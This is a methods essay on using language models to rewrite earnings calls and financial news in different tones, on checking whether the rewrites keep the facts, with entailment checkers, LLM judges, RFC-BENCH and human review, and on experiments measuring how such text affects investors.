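The models tended to label neutral pairs as entailed, often because they assumed something plausible that was not in the text. This is the worst kind of error for an experiment on tone, because it hides information that the rewrite added. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to write sentences that followed from a financial text. Finance experts agreed that they did in only 54% of cases, often because GPT-4 had added information. If one model adds plausible details and another accepts them, the check will miss many false claims.

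More recent checkers still make many errors. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson tested theirs on 29,320 claims from 11 public datasets, none of which consists of company disclosures. Their system, which their company sells, accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. The average of the two rates, 79.5%, matches the best published result. One of the commercial models that the system uses accepted 89.1% of the supported claims when run alone but caught only 66.6% of the unsupported ones.

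Checking one sentence at a time helps catch factual errors. In a set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while a single model caught 21. In eight of the 15 cases that only their system got right, it succeeded because it read the summary sentence by sentence, which isolated one wrong detail. A checker that reads a whole rewritten paragraph at once can easily miss an error because most of the paragraph is right.

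Error rates that look tolerable for one claim add up over a document. If a model altered two of the 40 claims in a rewrite, a checker with the error rates of Hobbs and Hinson's system would flag, on average, 1.5 of the altered claims and about seven of the 38 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in five would mark a real error. If the errors were independent, a perfectly faithful version with 40 claims would pass without a flag only about three times in 10,000 (0.819⁴⁰), so discarding every flagged version would discard nearly all versions, including faithful ones. The flags are more useful for choosing which sentences a person should read.

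Some of these apparent errors are faults in the tests. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether a document with the figure 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score rose from 76% to 86%. Adding worked examples to the instructions also improved 11 of the 12 language models they tested. An experimenter could likewise add worked examples from disclosures.

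Requiring entailment in both directions rejects many good paraphrases. *VersionRAG* (2025) compared this test with a language model's verdicts on 17,377 answers to questions about software. The model accepted 4,521 answers that failed the two-way test and rejected only 405 that passed it. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, only 2.5% of the answers the model accepted were wrong, so most of the 4,521 were probably right. The researchers conclude that a stricter test is not more accurate.

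Discarding versions can also distort the experiment. If optimistic rewrites fail more often than neutral ones, the remaining optimistic and neutral versions will come from different sets of companies, and the optimistic set may have more good news to report. If a version fails and a new attempt does not fix it, the experimenter should drop all versions of that document, so that every comparison is still within the same company.

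### Comparing certainty, causes and emphasis

The claim comparison can in principle also catch changes of certainty, but in practice language models miss many of them. "The orders will arrive" entails "the orders may arrive", but not the other way round, so replacing one with the other should fail the entailment check in one of the two directions.

Kaliutau planted a change in one sentence of each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and had Gemma 4 reword the rest without touching that sentence. Four language models were then asked whether the meaning was still the same as in the original. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 16% of the changes when the rest of the passage was left as it was and 78% when Gemma had reworded it, although the altered sentence was identical in both cases. It approved one passage after describing the change from "often" to "always"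 as minor. The higher rate is the relevant one for disclosures, because rewriting a disclosure usually rewords most of it.

Giving the models a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and causes cut DeepSeek's false approvals to 1% and Gemma's from 79% to 24%. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist leads a model to reject a sound paraphrase, so an experimenter who uses it should measure that too.

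Certainty is easier to judge by comparing two texts than by scoring each one alone. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had GPT-5.4-mini judge which of two texts expressed its main finding with more certainty, without being told which was the original, and then repeated the test with the order reversed. The model agreed with the average human judgment more closely than a typical individual did. One person's judgment is not enough, because people agreed only weakly with one another, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

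Using this test, Belem and colleagues found that five models changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased. Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of the model Matera used, had the highest rate. Across the study, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. A neutral rewrite may therefore sound more confident than the original, even if the prompt didn't ask for that.

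It is common to always choose the most likely next word, which makes a rewrite easier to reproduce but also increased the changes in certainty. Repeated rewriting is also common and can add to these changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, so methods that rewrite a text twice should be used with care.

For each forecast, the experimenter should list the event, its direction and size, the deadline and any conditions. "We expect growth if rates fall" and "we expect growth" may sound equally certain, but only the first has a condition.

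**Causes.** A rewrite can add a causal claim even if it reports the same events. The neutral passage about postponed orders reports a fall in revenue and then the postponements, without saying that one caused the other. If a model joins the two sentences with "because", the rewrite attributes the whole fall to the postponements and makes it look temporary.

A rewrite can keep every claim and still change the emphasis. To detect reordering, the experimenter can number the claims in the original and list those numbers in the order they appear in the rewrite. The experimenter can also compare the share of words about good news in each text. If a new contract takes up 20% of the words in the original and 45% in the rewrite, readers may come away with a different impression. Neither measure will detect the "only" in "down only 4%", so someone still has to read the two texts side by side.

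### Six published excerpts

Matera published one before-and-after excerpt for each of the six ways of rewriting a call. The only numeral in any of them is the 2 in "Q2", which the rewrite keeps. All six therefore pass the figure check, but far fewer would pass a comparison of their claims.

| Direction | Lost from the original | Added or changed in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Performance was "in line with our expectations" | Performance was "excellent, surpassing expectations", and reaffirmed the business model's strength |
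| Confidence | The product's rollout is at an early stage | The product is "already exceeding expectations" |
| Guidance | Demand should be steady, and some uncertainty remains | Demand is accelerating, revenue will grow next quarter and margins should expand |
| Uncertainty | Momentum should continue next quarter | Costs, geopolitics and weak European demand are possible problems |
| Global focus | New retail partnerships were the main reason for the results | Consumer confidence and steadier supply chains helped the results |
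| Jargon | Little | The changes will "ensure cross-functional synergies" |

The sentiment pair fails in both directions, because a company that performed in line with its expectations did not surpass them. Dropping "our" makes the error worse, because listeners on an earnings call may well take "expectations" to mean analysts' forecasts. The rewrite could then also make a false claim about the earnings surprise, even though it contains no digits.

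The confidence pair turns a forecast about a new product into a report of its current success. Removing the hedge alone would have produced "our new product line will perform well". The guidance pair changes the forecasts, replacing steady demand with accelerating demand and adding revenue growth by a particular date.

Some additions are harder to spot. The rewrite for uncertainty warns of a "slower-than-expected demand recovery in Europe", which implies that the company depends on European demand, that demand there had fallen and that managers expected it to recover. None of this is in the original. A checker that tests only the main statement, that managers are cautious, would miss all three additions. The global-focus rewrite keeps the good results but gives a different cause for them. Investors have reason to care about the cause because a company has more control over its partnerships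 than over consumer confidence.

The jargon version comes closest to changing only the wording. The original describes streamlining operations to match production to demand, and "agile capacity realignment" keeps most of that meaning. But the jargon version also promises synergies, which the original doesn't mention. The jargon instruction included a requirement to keep the facts the same, which may have helped, though a single excerpt can't prove it.

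There are good arguments in Matera's defence. The excerpts are illustrations that Matera may have chosen because the changes are easy to see, so they can't show how often Llama altered facts across thousands of calls. Matera also sets out to vary "narratives", including which topics managers emphasise, and in several places promises to hold only the quantitative content fixed. Some of the additions also follow the instructions for guidance and global focus.

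This defence works better for some directions than for others. The instructions for sentiment and confidence called for enthusiasm and decisive language, not better results, yet both excerpts contain better results. These two directions are also the closest to a pure change of tone. Matera sometimes makes the stronger claim that the versions are "semantically equivalent, but stylistically distinct", but at least five of the six excerpts do not fit that description.

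A better version of the sentiment sentence could be "This quarter's performance was right in line with our expectations, and we are pleased with it." A better version of the confidence sentence could be "We are confident that our new product line will do well, although the rollout has only just begun." Both sound more positive than the originals without adding an invented result.

### What masking the numerals protects against

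Masking keeps wrong figures out of Matera's prediction, provided that the rewritten calls are masked in the same way as the originals. But it removes only the numbers. Phrases such as "surpassing expectations" and "accelerating demand" still reach the model, as does "doubled" if the program masks only digits. An added sentence about revenue also reaches the model, with a marker in place of its figure. If the model has learned to rely on such phrases in place of the missing figures, it will respond in much the same way to phrases that Llama has invented.

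Some of the predicted effect of optimism may therefore come from false news. Matera could test this by recalculating the average using only the optimistic versions whose claims match the originals in both directions. If the effect fell well below about 35 basis points, altered claims would be a likely reason, although the remaining versions might also be milder in tone.

Masking does not help in an experiment with human readers, because they need to see the figures to judge the company. A wrong number is as serious a problem in such an experiment as an invented success, so the experimenter has to run every check.

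### Whether tone can change while meaning stays fixed

Even the better version of the confidence sentence changes more than style. Managers who put a product's chance of success at 60% could honestly say they think it will perform well, but most would hesitate to say they are confident. Replacing "think" with "are confident" changes no figure or event, but it implies that success is more likely, or at least that managers believe it is.

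Researchers differ on whether a change in certainty counts as a change of meaning. Belem and colleagues treat certainty as separate from factual content, so in their view a sentence suggesting that X may cause Y has the same semantic meaning as one concluding that X does cause Y. Kaliutau regards the stronger wording as a new commitment and proposes testing for this by looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. For example, "the effect will persist" rules out the effect disappearing, which "the effect may persist" allows. The test works for forecasts because it doesn't require knowing the outcome.

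Kaliutau's stricter view suits disclosures better because investors act on probabilities. But under the test, "confident" rules out serious private doubts among managers, not the failure of the product, since a product can fail even when its managers were confident. The managers know whether they have such doubts, but the experimenter and a language model working from a transcript do not.

Optimism is easier than confidence to change without altering a disclosure's content. Managers can call the same result "solid" or "pleasing" without changing any event, cause or probability, so an experimenter who swaps such words can come close to changing only tone, though readers may still infer something from the choice of word. An experimenter cannot change confidence without also changing the message, because the degree of certainty is part of both.

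The practical solution is to decide before rewriting what must stay fixed and what may vary. In a study of optimism, the facts, the forecasts and the certainty of those forecasts should stay fixed, and only evaluative words should vary. A study of confidence has to let the certainty vary as well, and should report its result as the effect of stated certainty. Calling it an effect of style would imply that the changed wording gave readers no new information, when in fact it indicated better odds.

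## Checking rewritten text with experts and language models

Someone has to check that each rewrite preserves what the experimenter decided must stay fixed. In the best-documented attempt, Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to alter financial news and had people review the results in several rounds. The reviewers had more trouble with changes of tone than with changes to numbers, directions or causes. Language models can do much of the checking if they are also given the original text, but they have their own biases, and even a small error rate per paragraph adds up over a full-length earnings call.

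### Building RFC-BENCH

The RFC-BENCH benchmark is a fixed set of 1,826 pairs of paragraphs for testing and comparing models. One paragraph in each pair comes from Yahoo Finance news published between April and December 2025. In the other, GPT-4.1 changed the numbers, reversed the direction of the news, replaced the stated cause of an event or amplified the sentiment. The sentiment versions are the most similar to the rewritten texts in a study of tone. For these, GPT-4.1 had instructions to strengthen the tone mildly to moderately without changing any number, company, event or outcome, or adding causes, reactions or predictions.

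Two automatic filters came next. A sentiment version had to be 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as the original, or GPT-4.1 generated it again. FinBERT then checked that the tone had not flipped from positive to negative or the reverse. Both filters are easy to run and worth copying, but neither tests factual accuracy, so a rewrite that turned a good quarter into a record one could pass both.

The first expert, a doctoral student with finance degrees and some industry experience, read every rewrite and corrected or removed those that broke the rules. A second expert, who works in the financial industry, then audited 10–15% of the remaining rewrites. If fewer than 80% of those passed, the first expert had to revise the collection, and the audit started again.

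Two trained annotators, both master's students, then judged the rewrites independently. When both failed a rewrite, the first expert revised it and they judged it again. When they disagreed, the second expert and a strict annotator reviewed the case, and the first expert settled any remaining disputes. The researchers removed rewrites whose disputes nobody could settle.

| Kind of change | Passed the second expert's audit | Annotators agreed on validity | Kept in the end |
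|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 53 of 55 (96.4%) | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Numbers | 74 of 77 (96.1%) | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| Causes | 55 of 59 (93.2%) | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Sentiment | 38 of 47 (80.9%) | 84.6% | 80.3% |

Sentiment ranks last in every column. The nine failures in its audit are more worrying than they look, because the first expert had already reviewed all 47 rewrites and the guidelines told both experts to fail only "clear, major violations". One more failure would have sent the collection back for revision. Repeating an audit until it passes also inflates the final pass rate, because the audits stop once a sample passes, even by luck. Even without that problem, 38 passes out of 47 are consistent with a true pass rate from about 67% to 90%.

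The reasons for removal differ too. Reviewers could not resolve 53 of the 62 sentiment rewrites that the researchers dropped, but only 20 of the 72 dropped rewrites involving numbers. A second look usually settles whether a number has changed, but not how much stronger a tone can get before it becomes a new claim.

### What the agreement figures reveal

Two annotators can agree often without being reliable. If each of them passes 90% of rewrites at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

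κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa on whether a rewrite was valid was 0.86 for numbers and 0.69 for sentiment.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every case gets the same answer. The annotators also judged whether each paragraph was in the right category. For reversed direction they agreed on 99.8% of 557 paragraphs, yet kappa was zero. This can happen if one annotator approves every paragraph and the other approves all but one, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 99.8%. Jiang and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but sets *P*ₑ to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of cases that the annotators approve. In this example AC1 is 0.998. An experimenter whose rewrites are mostly good should report the raw agreement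 and both statistics.

The published values also imply how often the annotators failed a rewrite. For sentiment, agreement was 0.846 and AC1 was 0.699, so *P*ₑ must be about 0.49, and *p* is either 0.58 or 0.42. The annotators therefore failed at least 42% of the sentiment rewrites on average, even though an expert had already corrected them. The same calculation for numbers gives about 15%. Kappa and the F1 scores in the same table give the same answers.

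Part of the gap between this 42% and the second expert's 19% arises because the experts and annotators followed different rules. The experts' guidelines allowed "moderate to strong" amplification, while the annotators were allowed to accept only mild to moderate strengthening and were told to fail words such as "stunning" and "devastating". A pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rules were applied. The final retention rate of 80.3% is consistent with the lower figure because the first expert repaired many of the failures before the annotators saw them again.

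### From possible losses to bankruptcy

Jiang and colleagues illustrate sentiment amplification with an example in which possible losses become the risk of a bankruptcy crisis. This example would probably have failed their own review, because the annotators' instructions prohibit new crises and say that a hedged statement must not become a dramatic prediction. A second illustration has the same fault. In the original, experts consider a stock among the most attractive opportunities for 2026, but in the rewrite they urge investors to go "all-in" immediately, which turns an opinion into an instruction.

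The researchers' examples of failed rewrites show the inconsistency more clearly. In one, the original text describes continued pressure on prices among Chinese electric car makers and a 26% smaller loss at Nio. In the rewrite, a price war threatens the companies' survival. The researchers class this as exaggeration, and by that standard describing a bankruptcy crisis is also exaggeration.

Such drift is tolerable in a benchmark for misinformation, because a paragraph with an invented crisis still deserves the label "misinformation", but not in an experiment on tone, where readers would be responding to the crisis rather than the tone. An experimenter can copy most of the review process but should not copy the 80% threshold, which allows one audited rewrite in five to be bad. The reviewers also need a list of borderline cases, with a ruling on each, written before they start. The person who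 repairs the rewrites should not also give them final approval, as the first expert did here.

### One text or two

Jiang and colleagues used the finished pairs to test 14 language models on two tasks. In the first, a model had to classify one paragraph as true or false. Half the paragraphs were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The best model without worked examples, DeepSeek-reasoner, scored 53.6%. Worked examples helped a little, and GPT-4.1 reached 58.4% with two (the paper's introduction gives a lower best score, 56.7%). In the second task, a model had to identify the kind of change from the original and altered versions together. Most models scored between 85% and 97%, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 57.5%.

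The wording of the first task may explain some of the failures. The prompt asked models to check whether the information was false and to answer "true" or "false", so a model that had detected false information could reasonably answer "true". This ambiguity could explain why GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%, which is too far below 50% to be due to chance over thousands of paragraphs. In the sentiment cases, a model is also arguably right to call a rewrite true if it only strengthens the tone and keeps every fact, as the rules require.

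But a clearer question does not make the task much easier. In *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Hoang and Nguyen (2026) asked untrained versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, whether the information was "true or false", and the models still scored between 49% and 56%. In one example, Hilton's shares are up 11.2% since its last earnings report in the original headline and 0.6% in the altered one. Both gains are ordinary, so even careful reading cannot reveal which headline is fake.

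Without the original, a model judges a text by how plausible it seems. One model in Jiang and colleagues' study rejected a genuine report that Tesla's earnings could fall by nearly 30%, on the grounds that the forecast was speculative. In the same analysis, a model accepted an altered story about McDonald's in the style of a Reuters report, and its response stated that the figures matched verified reporting. An LLM judge that is given only the rewrite will make the same kinds of error, so it always needs the original as well.

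A judge needs both texts, but having them is not enough. In the second task, every pair contained a change and the model only had to name its type, whereas a judge in an experiment has to decide whether there is a change at all. The scores of 85% to 97% therefore don't measure how often a model would reject a faithful rewrite. They may also overstate how often it would notice an unfaithful one, since DeepSeek V4 Flash saw both texts in Kaliutau's experiment and still missed most of the planted changes in reworded passages.

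Newer models have scored about the same on the second task, where there was little room to improve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mint-Agent* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.3% and GPT-5.6-Sol 94.7%, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5 Mini in the original study. Their own model, trained for financial work, scored 98.3%. They did not run the task with a single paragraph.

A company that uses AI to make its report more optimistic publishes only the optimistic version, so investors, like a model given a single paragraph, cannot compare it with the draft. Jiang and colleagues did not test people on the task, but their results suggest that careful reading will not protect investors from a well-written change of emphasis. Comparing the report with other sources, such as the accounts, last year's report and what competitors say, is more promising.

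### Detectors that may have seen the answer

Models trained on RFC-BENCH appear to solve the single-paragraph task. Hoang and Nguyen won a competition based on the benchmark, with 95.4% accuracy on the public test and 96.3% on the private one. *MFMDQwen* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 95.4%. If these detectors could really recognise misleading text from a single paragraph, investors could use them to screen disclosures.

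The detectors' accuracy suggests that the task has a shortcut. In 703 of the 1,826 pairs, only the numbers were meant to change. If such changes left no trace in the wording, a detector could only guess at them, and its accuracy could not exceed about 81% even if it were perfect on everything else. A detector that scores 96% must therefore be using other cues. Training also made even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, about as accurate as the largest, which is further evidence of a shortcut.

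A model could take a shortcut by relying on memorised text. Hoang and Nguyen first divided the data at random, so the genuine version of an altered test paragraph could be in the training data. The errors were concentrated in test paragraphs for which neither version was in the training data. Hoang and Nguyen deny that this shows reliance on memorised text and attribute it to the limits of the task, but memorisation explains it at least as well.

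A detector could also learn GPT-4.1's style and so identify text that GPT-4.1 has rewritten, whether or not the text is misleading. In one pair about a bond sale by Alibaba, GPT-4.1 was supposed to change only the numbers but also replaced "said" with "stated" and "eclipsing" with "surpassing". Neutral rewrites by GPT-4.1 would have tested this, because a detector relying on style would wrongly flag them, but the benchmark has none. The detection skill also doesn't clearly transfer to other tasks. On a set of claims to be checked against company reports, Liu and colleagues' model scored 70%, while the general model they had started from scored at least 75%.

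### How LLM judges go wrong

Researchers have studied LLM judges for about two years. Most studies ask judges to rate the quality of answers, so their errors may be larger or smaller on rewritten disclosures, but several of the known biases would be especially harmful there.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists sentiment and length among the features that sway LLM judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) states that judges favor a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. An experiment on tone varies the same feature that biases the judge, so a judge with this bias will be less strict with the confident versions, which are the most likely to contain invented successes.

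Language models used as judges tend to favour text that they or similar models have written. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts this effect at 10–25%, compared with 5–15% for the order of the answers and 10–20% for length. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better, which makes the size of the bias hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by using three other models as reference judges. Matera used one model for both rewriting and judging, without any reference judges.

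Choosing a different model as judge helps, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that preferences can extend to whole families of models. Judges also give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, according to research cited in *Play Favorites* (2025). A fluent AI rewrite is likely to be more predictable than a transcript of a manager speaking, even to a judge made by a different company.

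**Wording and order.** *JudgeSense* (2026) cites evidence that a model judge's reliability depends heavily on the prompt template. It also cites a test of thirteen judges that found a general tendency towards leniency. Some researchers reply that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring of the answers. Whoever is right, an experimenter can easily ask the question in three or four wordings and count how many verdicts change. The experimenter can just as easily reverse the order of the texts, and a person should read any passage whose verdict changes as a result.

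**Two questions in one.** A combined question about facts and tone, like Matera's, can also let success on one part excuse failure on the other. The remedy is to ask separately:

- Does text A make any claim that text B does not?
- Does text B make any claim that text A does not?
- Does either text state a shared claim more firmly?
- Which text sounds more optimistic?

The prompt should not reveal to the judge which text is the original or what tone the experimenter wanted. Asking about tone in a separate request prevents the judge's impression of the tone from affecting its answers about the facts.

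### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Experimenters often validate a language-model judge by showing that it usually agrees with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which this fails. A student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI system's answers to 60 questions. The judge scores the plain answers 0.08 points lower out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which suggests that the mode makes no difference. The judge agrees well with human ratings, with a coefficient of 0.83, but it favours long answers, and the plain ones are shorter. Once the student corrects for the judge's errors in each condition, the results show that the plain-writing mode helps.

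The correction, prediction-powered inference, needs human labels for a random sample of the texts:

corrected average = judge's average over all texts + average of (human − judge) in the sample.

Suppose a language model judge flags 4% of the optimistic versions and 4% of the neutral ones as altered. In a random sample of the optimistic versions, people find altered facts in 9% and the judge in 3%. Adding this difference of 6 percentage points to the judge's original 4% gives a corrected rate of 10%. In a random sample of the neutral versions, people and the judge both find altered facts in 3%, so the rate stays at 4%. The corrected rate is therefore two and a half times as high for the optimistic versions, even though the judge flagged the same percentage of both sets.

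A single sample that mixes all the tones would hide this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing models, and says that anyone who uses one calibration for several models has to justify it. It also recommends reporting the size of the calibration set and what the confidence intervals cover.

Planting errors is a cheaper way to measure how many errors a judge misses. The experimenter takes rewrites that people have approved, changes "may" to "will" in some, drops a caveat or adds an invented success in others, and mixes them with unaltered ones. The judge's verdicts then show what share of the planted errors it catches and how often it flags an unaltered rewrite. The planted errors should resemble those the rewriting model really makes, since a judge that catches clumsy insertions may still miss fluent ones. The estimate is rough with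 only 100 planted errors. If the judge catches 80 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

### How many altered facts get through

Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 passages and alters a fact in 15% of them. The judge catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest.

| | Altered | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judging | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Judge rejects | 120 | 42.5 | 162.5 |
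| Judge accepts | 30 | 807.5 | 837.5 |

Of the accepted passages, 30 out of 837.5, or about 3.6%, still have an altered fact. This may be tolerable if each participant reads one passage. A full call is another matter. If errors are independent, the chance that a call of 30 paragraphs has at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.036)³⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. To bring this below 5%, the judge would have to catch about 99% of the altered passages. The uncertainty in the catch rate matters as well. At 71% the chance is nearly four in five, and at 87% it is about one in two.

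Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If they cluster in difficult calls, fewer calls will contain errors, but those that do will contain several. Either way, the comparison between tones becomes less reliable. Suppose the same model alters only 5% of passages when it writes neutral versions. After the same judge checks them, 1.1% of all passages remain altered, and about 28% of neutral calls contain an error, compared with 67% of optimistic ones.

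A second judge with the same error rates would reduce the share of altered passages to about 0.8% and the share of affected calls to about one in five, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. If both judges miss the same fluent additions, the second would hardly reduce either share.

The judge's verdicts can also be used to estimate how often the rewriting model alters facts. Here the judge rejects 16.25% of the passages, which is not the true rate of 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's two error rates from cases that people have also labelled. The standard correction is

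true rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate),

which gives (0.1625 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.15. The denominator shows whether the judge is any use. With a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, it would be only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the share rejected would move the estimate by ten.

### How many passages people should check

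After the judge has finished, people should read a random sample of the passages it accepted. If they find no errors in *n* passages, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from asking what error rate *r* would make a clean sample just 5% likely:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 clean passages, the bound is 1%. If the readers find one error among the 300, it rises to about 1.6%.

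The rule assumes that readers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the bound after 300 clean passages is about 1.25%. The disagreements over RFC-BENCH suggest that readers will miss more errors in tone and certainty than in numbers, so two people should read each passage and record their verdicts before discussing them. The bound also applies only to the kind of version they read. If the 300 passages are split evenly between optimistic, cautious and neutral versions, the bound for each kind is 3%.

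An error rate of 1% per paragraph could leave an altered fact in 26% of 30-paragraph calls. Showing that this risk is below 5% would require checking about 1,750 paragraphs for each tone and finding no errors. Few experimenters can check that many, which is a strong reason to use short excerpts in experiments with human participants. At the same error rate, a three-paragraph excerpt has about a 3% risk of containing an altered fact, and if there are only a few dozen excerpts, two people can read every version in full.

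## Measuring the effect on human readers

AI-written text can change people's decisions about a company. In one experiment, finance professionals made less accurate decisions after they read further analysis, some of it written by GPT-4. But experimenters have so far usually varied the facts, the format or the stated author along with the tone. A test that isolates tone is affordable, since comparing three versions of a disclosure takes about 525 people if the effect is moderate, for perhaps fifteen minutes each.

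### Thirteen readers and GPT-4

Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, recruited eight finance students and five finance professionals. Each participant read a neutral summary of an earnings call, written by a journalist or GPT-4, and predicted whether the company's shares would rise or fall over three trading days. Participants then read a second text about the same call, which argued for one side. They could then revise their prediction. Some of these second texts were reports by professional analysts. GPT-4 wrote the others, either as a financial analyst or, in a more promotional style, as a stock promoter. The researchers removed the companies' names so that participants could not use prior knowledge of them.

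GPT-4's texts changed 31.3% of the students' predictions, while the analysts' reports changed 25.0%. Among the professionals, GPT-4's texts changed 24.7% of predictions and the analysts' reports changed 28.3%. The table shows the GPT-4 results by style and stance.

| GPT-4's text | Students who changed | Professionals who changed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, plain | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| Positive, promotional | 18.9% | 31.8% |
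| Negative, plain | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Negative, promotional | 42.9% | 36.4% |

Professionals changed their predictions more than twice as often after reading a promotional text as after reading a plain one. In a statistical model, the promotional style roughly tripled the professionals' odds of changing their predictions (p = 0.037) and had no effect on the students. Yet the professionals rated the promotional texts only slightly more convincing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.80), so an experiment that measured only their opinions of the texts would have missed the effect.

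The evidence for this effect is weak. The percentages for positive texts fit 3 and 7 changed predictions out of 22, so the difference between them may be only four predictions. The statistical model also treats all the predictions as independent, although the same five people made them, and one suggestible professional could account for much of the difference.

### Why the predictions got worse

Students were right 61.2% of the time before reading the second text and 45.8% of the time afterwards. For professionals, the figure fell from 61.3% to 44.7%. These figures cover all the second texts, including the analysts' reports, so GPT-4 may not have caused the whole fall.

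Accuracy fell by more than it would have if readers had changed their predictions at random. If people who are right 61% of the time reverse 30% of their predictions at random, their accuracy falls by about 7 points. Here it fell by 15 to 17 points, which implies that at least three-quarters of the changes were from right to wrong. The second texts may have argued for the wrong side more often than the right one. Chance could also explain part of the fall, because 75 calls provide only 75 share-price outcomes, regardless of the number of readers.

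Takayanagi and colleagues limited the study to 75 calls because testing all 234 available cases would have cost about $4,000. They first ran the cases through a forecasting model and kept those in which the second text changed the model's prediction. This cut the cost to about $1,280, but it probably also selected unusually persuasive texts. They acknowledge that the effects may be smaller in other cases.

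The comparison between styles does not isolate tone either. The researchers told GPT-4 to focus on key financial metrics for the plain texts but not for the promotional ones, so the two styles may contain different facts. All the texts were also analyses. Readers expect an analyst to have an opinion, but they may be more suspicious of a company praising itself.

Some participants would probably have changed their predictions when asked a second time, even without reading a new text. The experiment didn't test this, so the size of the effect is unknown. The yes-or-no question is also a problem, because someone who has already predicted a rise cannot give a more optimistic answer. If 80% of first predictions were rises, a negative text could reverse four times as many of them as an equally persuasive positive one. This might explain some of the students' apparent sensitivity to bad news. Asking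 for a numerical forecast would avoid this problem.

### Other experiments with AI-written text

Keeley (2023), in *Cash, Credibility, and Conversion*, surveyed 146 people who worked in finance in China. Some read part of a real Coca-Cola earnings call from 2018, and others read a gloomy version that ChatGPT had invented. Readers of the invented version expected the share price to fall instead of rise, and invested about $140 less of a hypothetical $1,000 in the shares. The two groups found their texts about equally credible.

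However, ChatGPT had changed the facts, reporting a 5% fall in operating income when it had risen by 34%. About two-thirds of the readers who changed their view of the company cited the data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that professionals may accept false figures, but it provides little evidence about the effect of tone. Still, one participant explained why they believed the gloomy text by asking, "Who would splash dirty water on themselves?" Readers may trust a cautious version more because companies rarely volunteer bad news, so an experiment should test cautious versions as well as optimistic ones.

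Readers can also prefer a version because it discloses fewer problems. At the University of Auckland, Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers mixed three real corporate reports with statements that ChatGPT had written for a fictional forestry company. White (2026) reports in *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* that master's students who did not know which texts were AI-written rated those texts as more credible and were more willing to invest. Unlike the fictional company, the real companies had problems to disclose.

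In other studies, AI-written text has helped readers. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, gave three experienced investors daily digests of the Taiwanese stock market and asked them to pick shares that would rise or fall. The investors' average accuracy was 37% with journalists' morning briefs and 46% with GPT-4o's. With reports written for the close of trading, it was 47% for the journalists' versions and 55–58% for GPT-4o's. But the journalists' versions were transcripts of broadcasts, while GPT-4o worked from a selected list of shares and, for the closing reports, some trading data, so the gain could come from better information or easier reading. Three AI investors given the same closing reports did better with the journalists' versions.

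A larger experiment, by Alex Kim and four co-authors, used transcripts of earnings calls from 200 companies. Participants read either the raw transcript or a ChatGPT summary written for one of two levels of expertise. LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that a summary matched to the reader's expertise improved the accuracy of earnings forecasts by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others. A rewrite that makes a call easier to follow may therefore improve forecasts even if its tone also distorts them.

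The way information is presented can affect readers even when the content is identical. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, had investors study two earnings releases with a fictional AI tool. Some typed questions and watched the answers appear word by word, while others saw the same questions and answers as static text. The first group rated their own ability higher but did worse on a quiz about the information. In a later experiment, this inflated self-assessment made investors more willing to invest. Experimenters should therefore present every version in the same layout and at the same speed.

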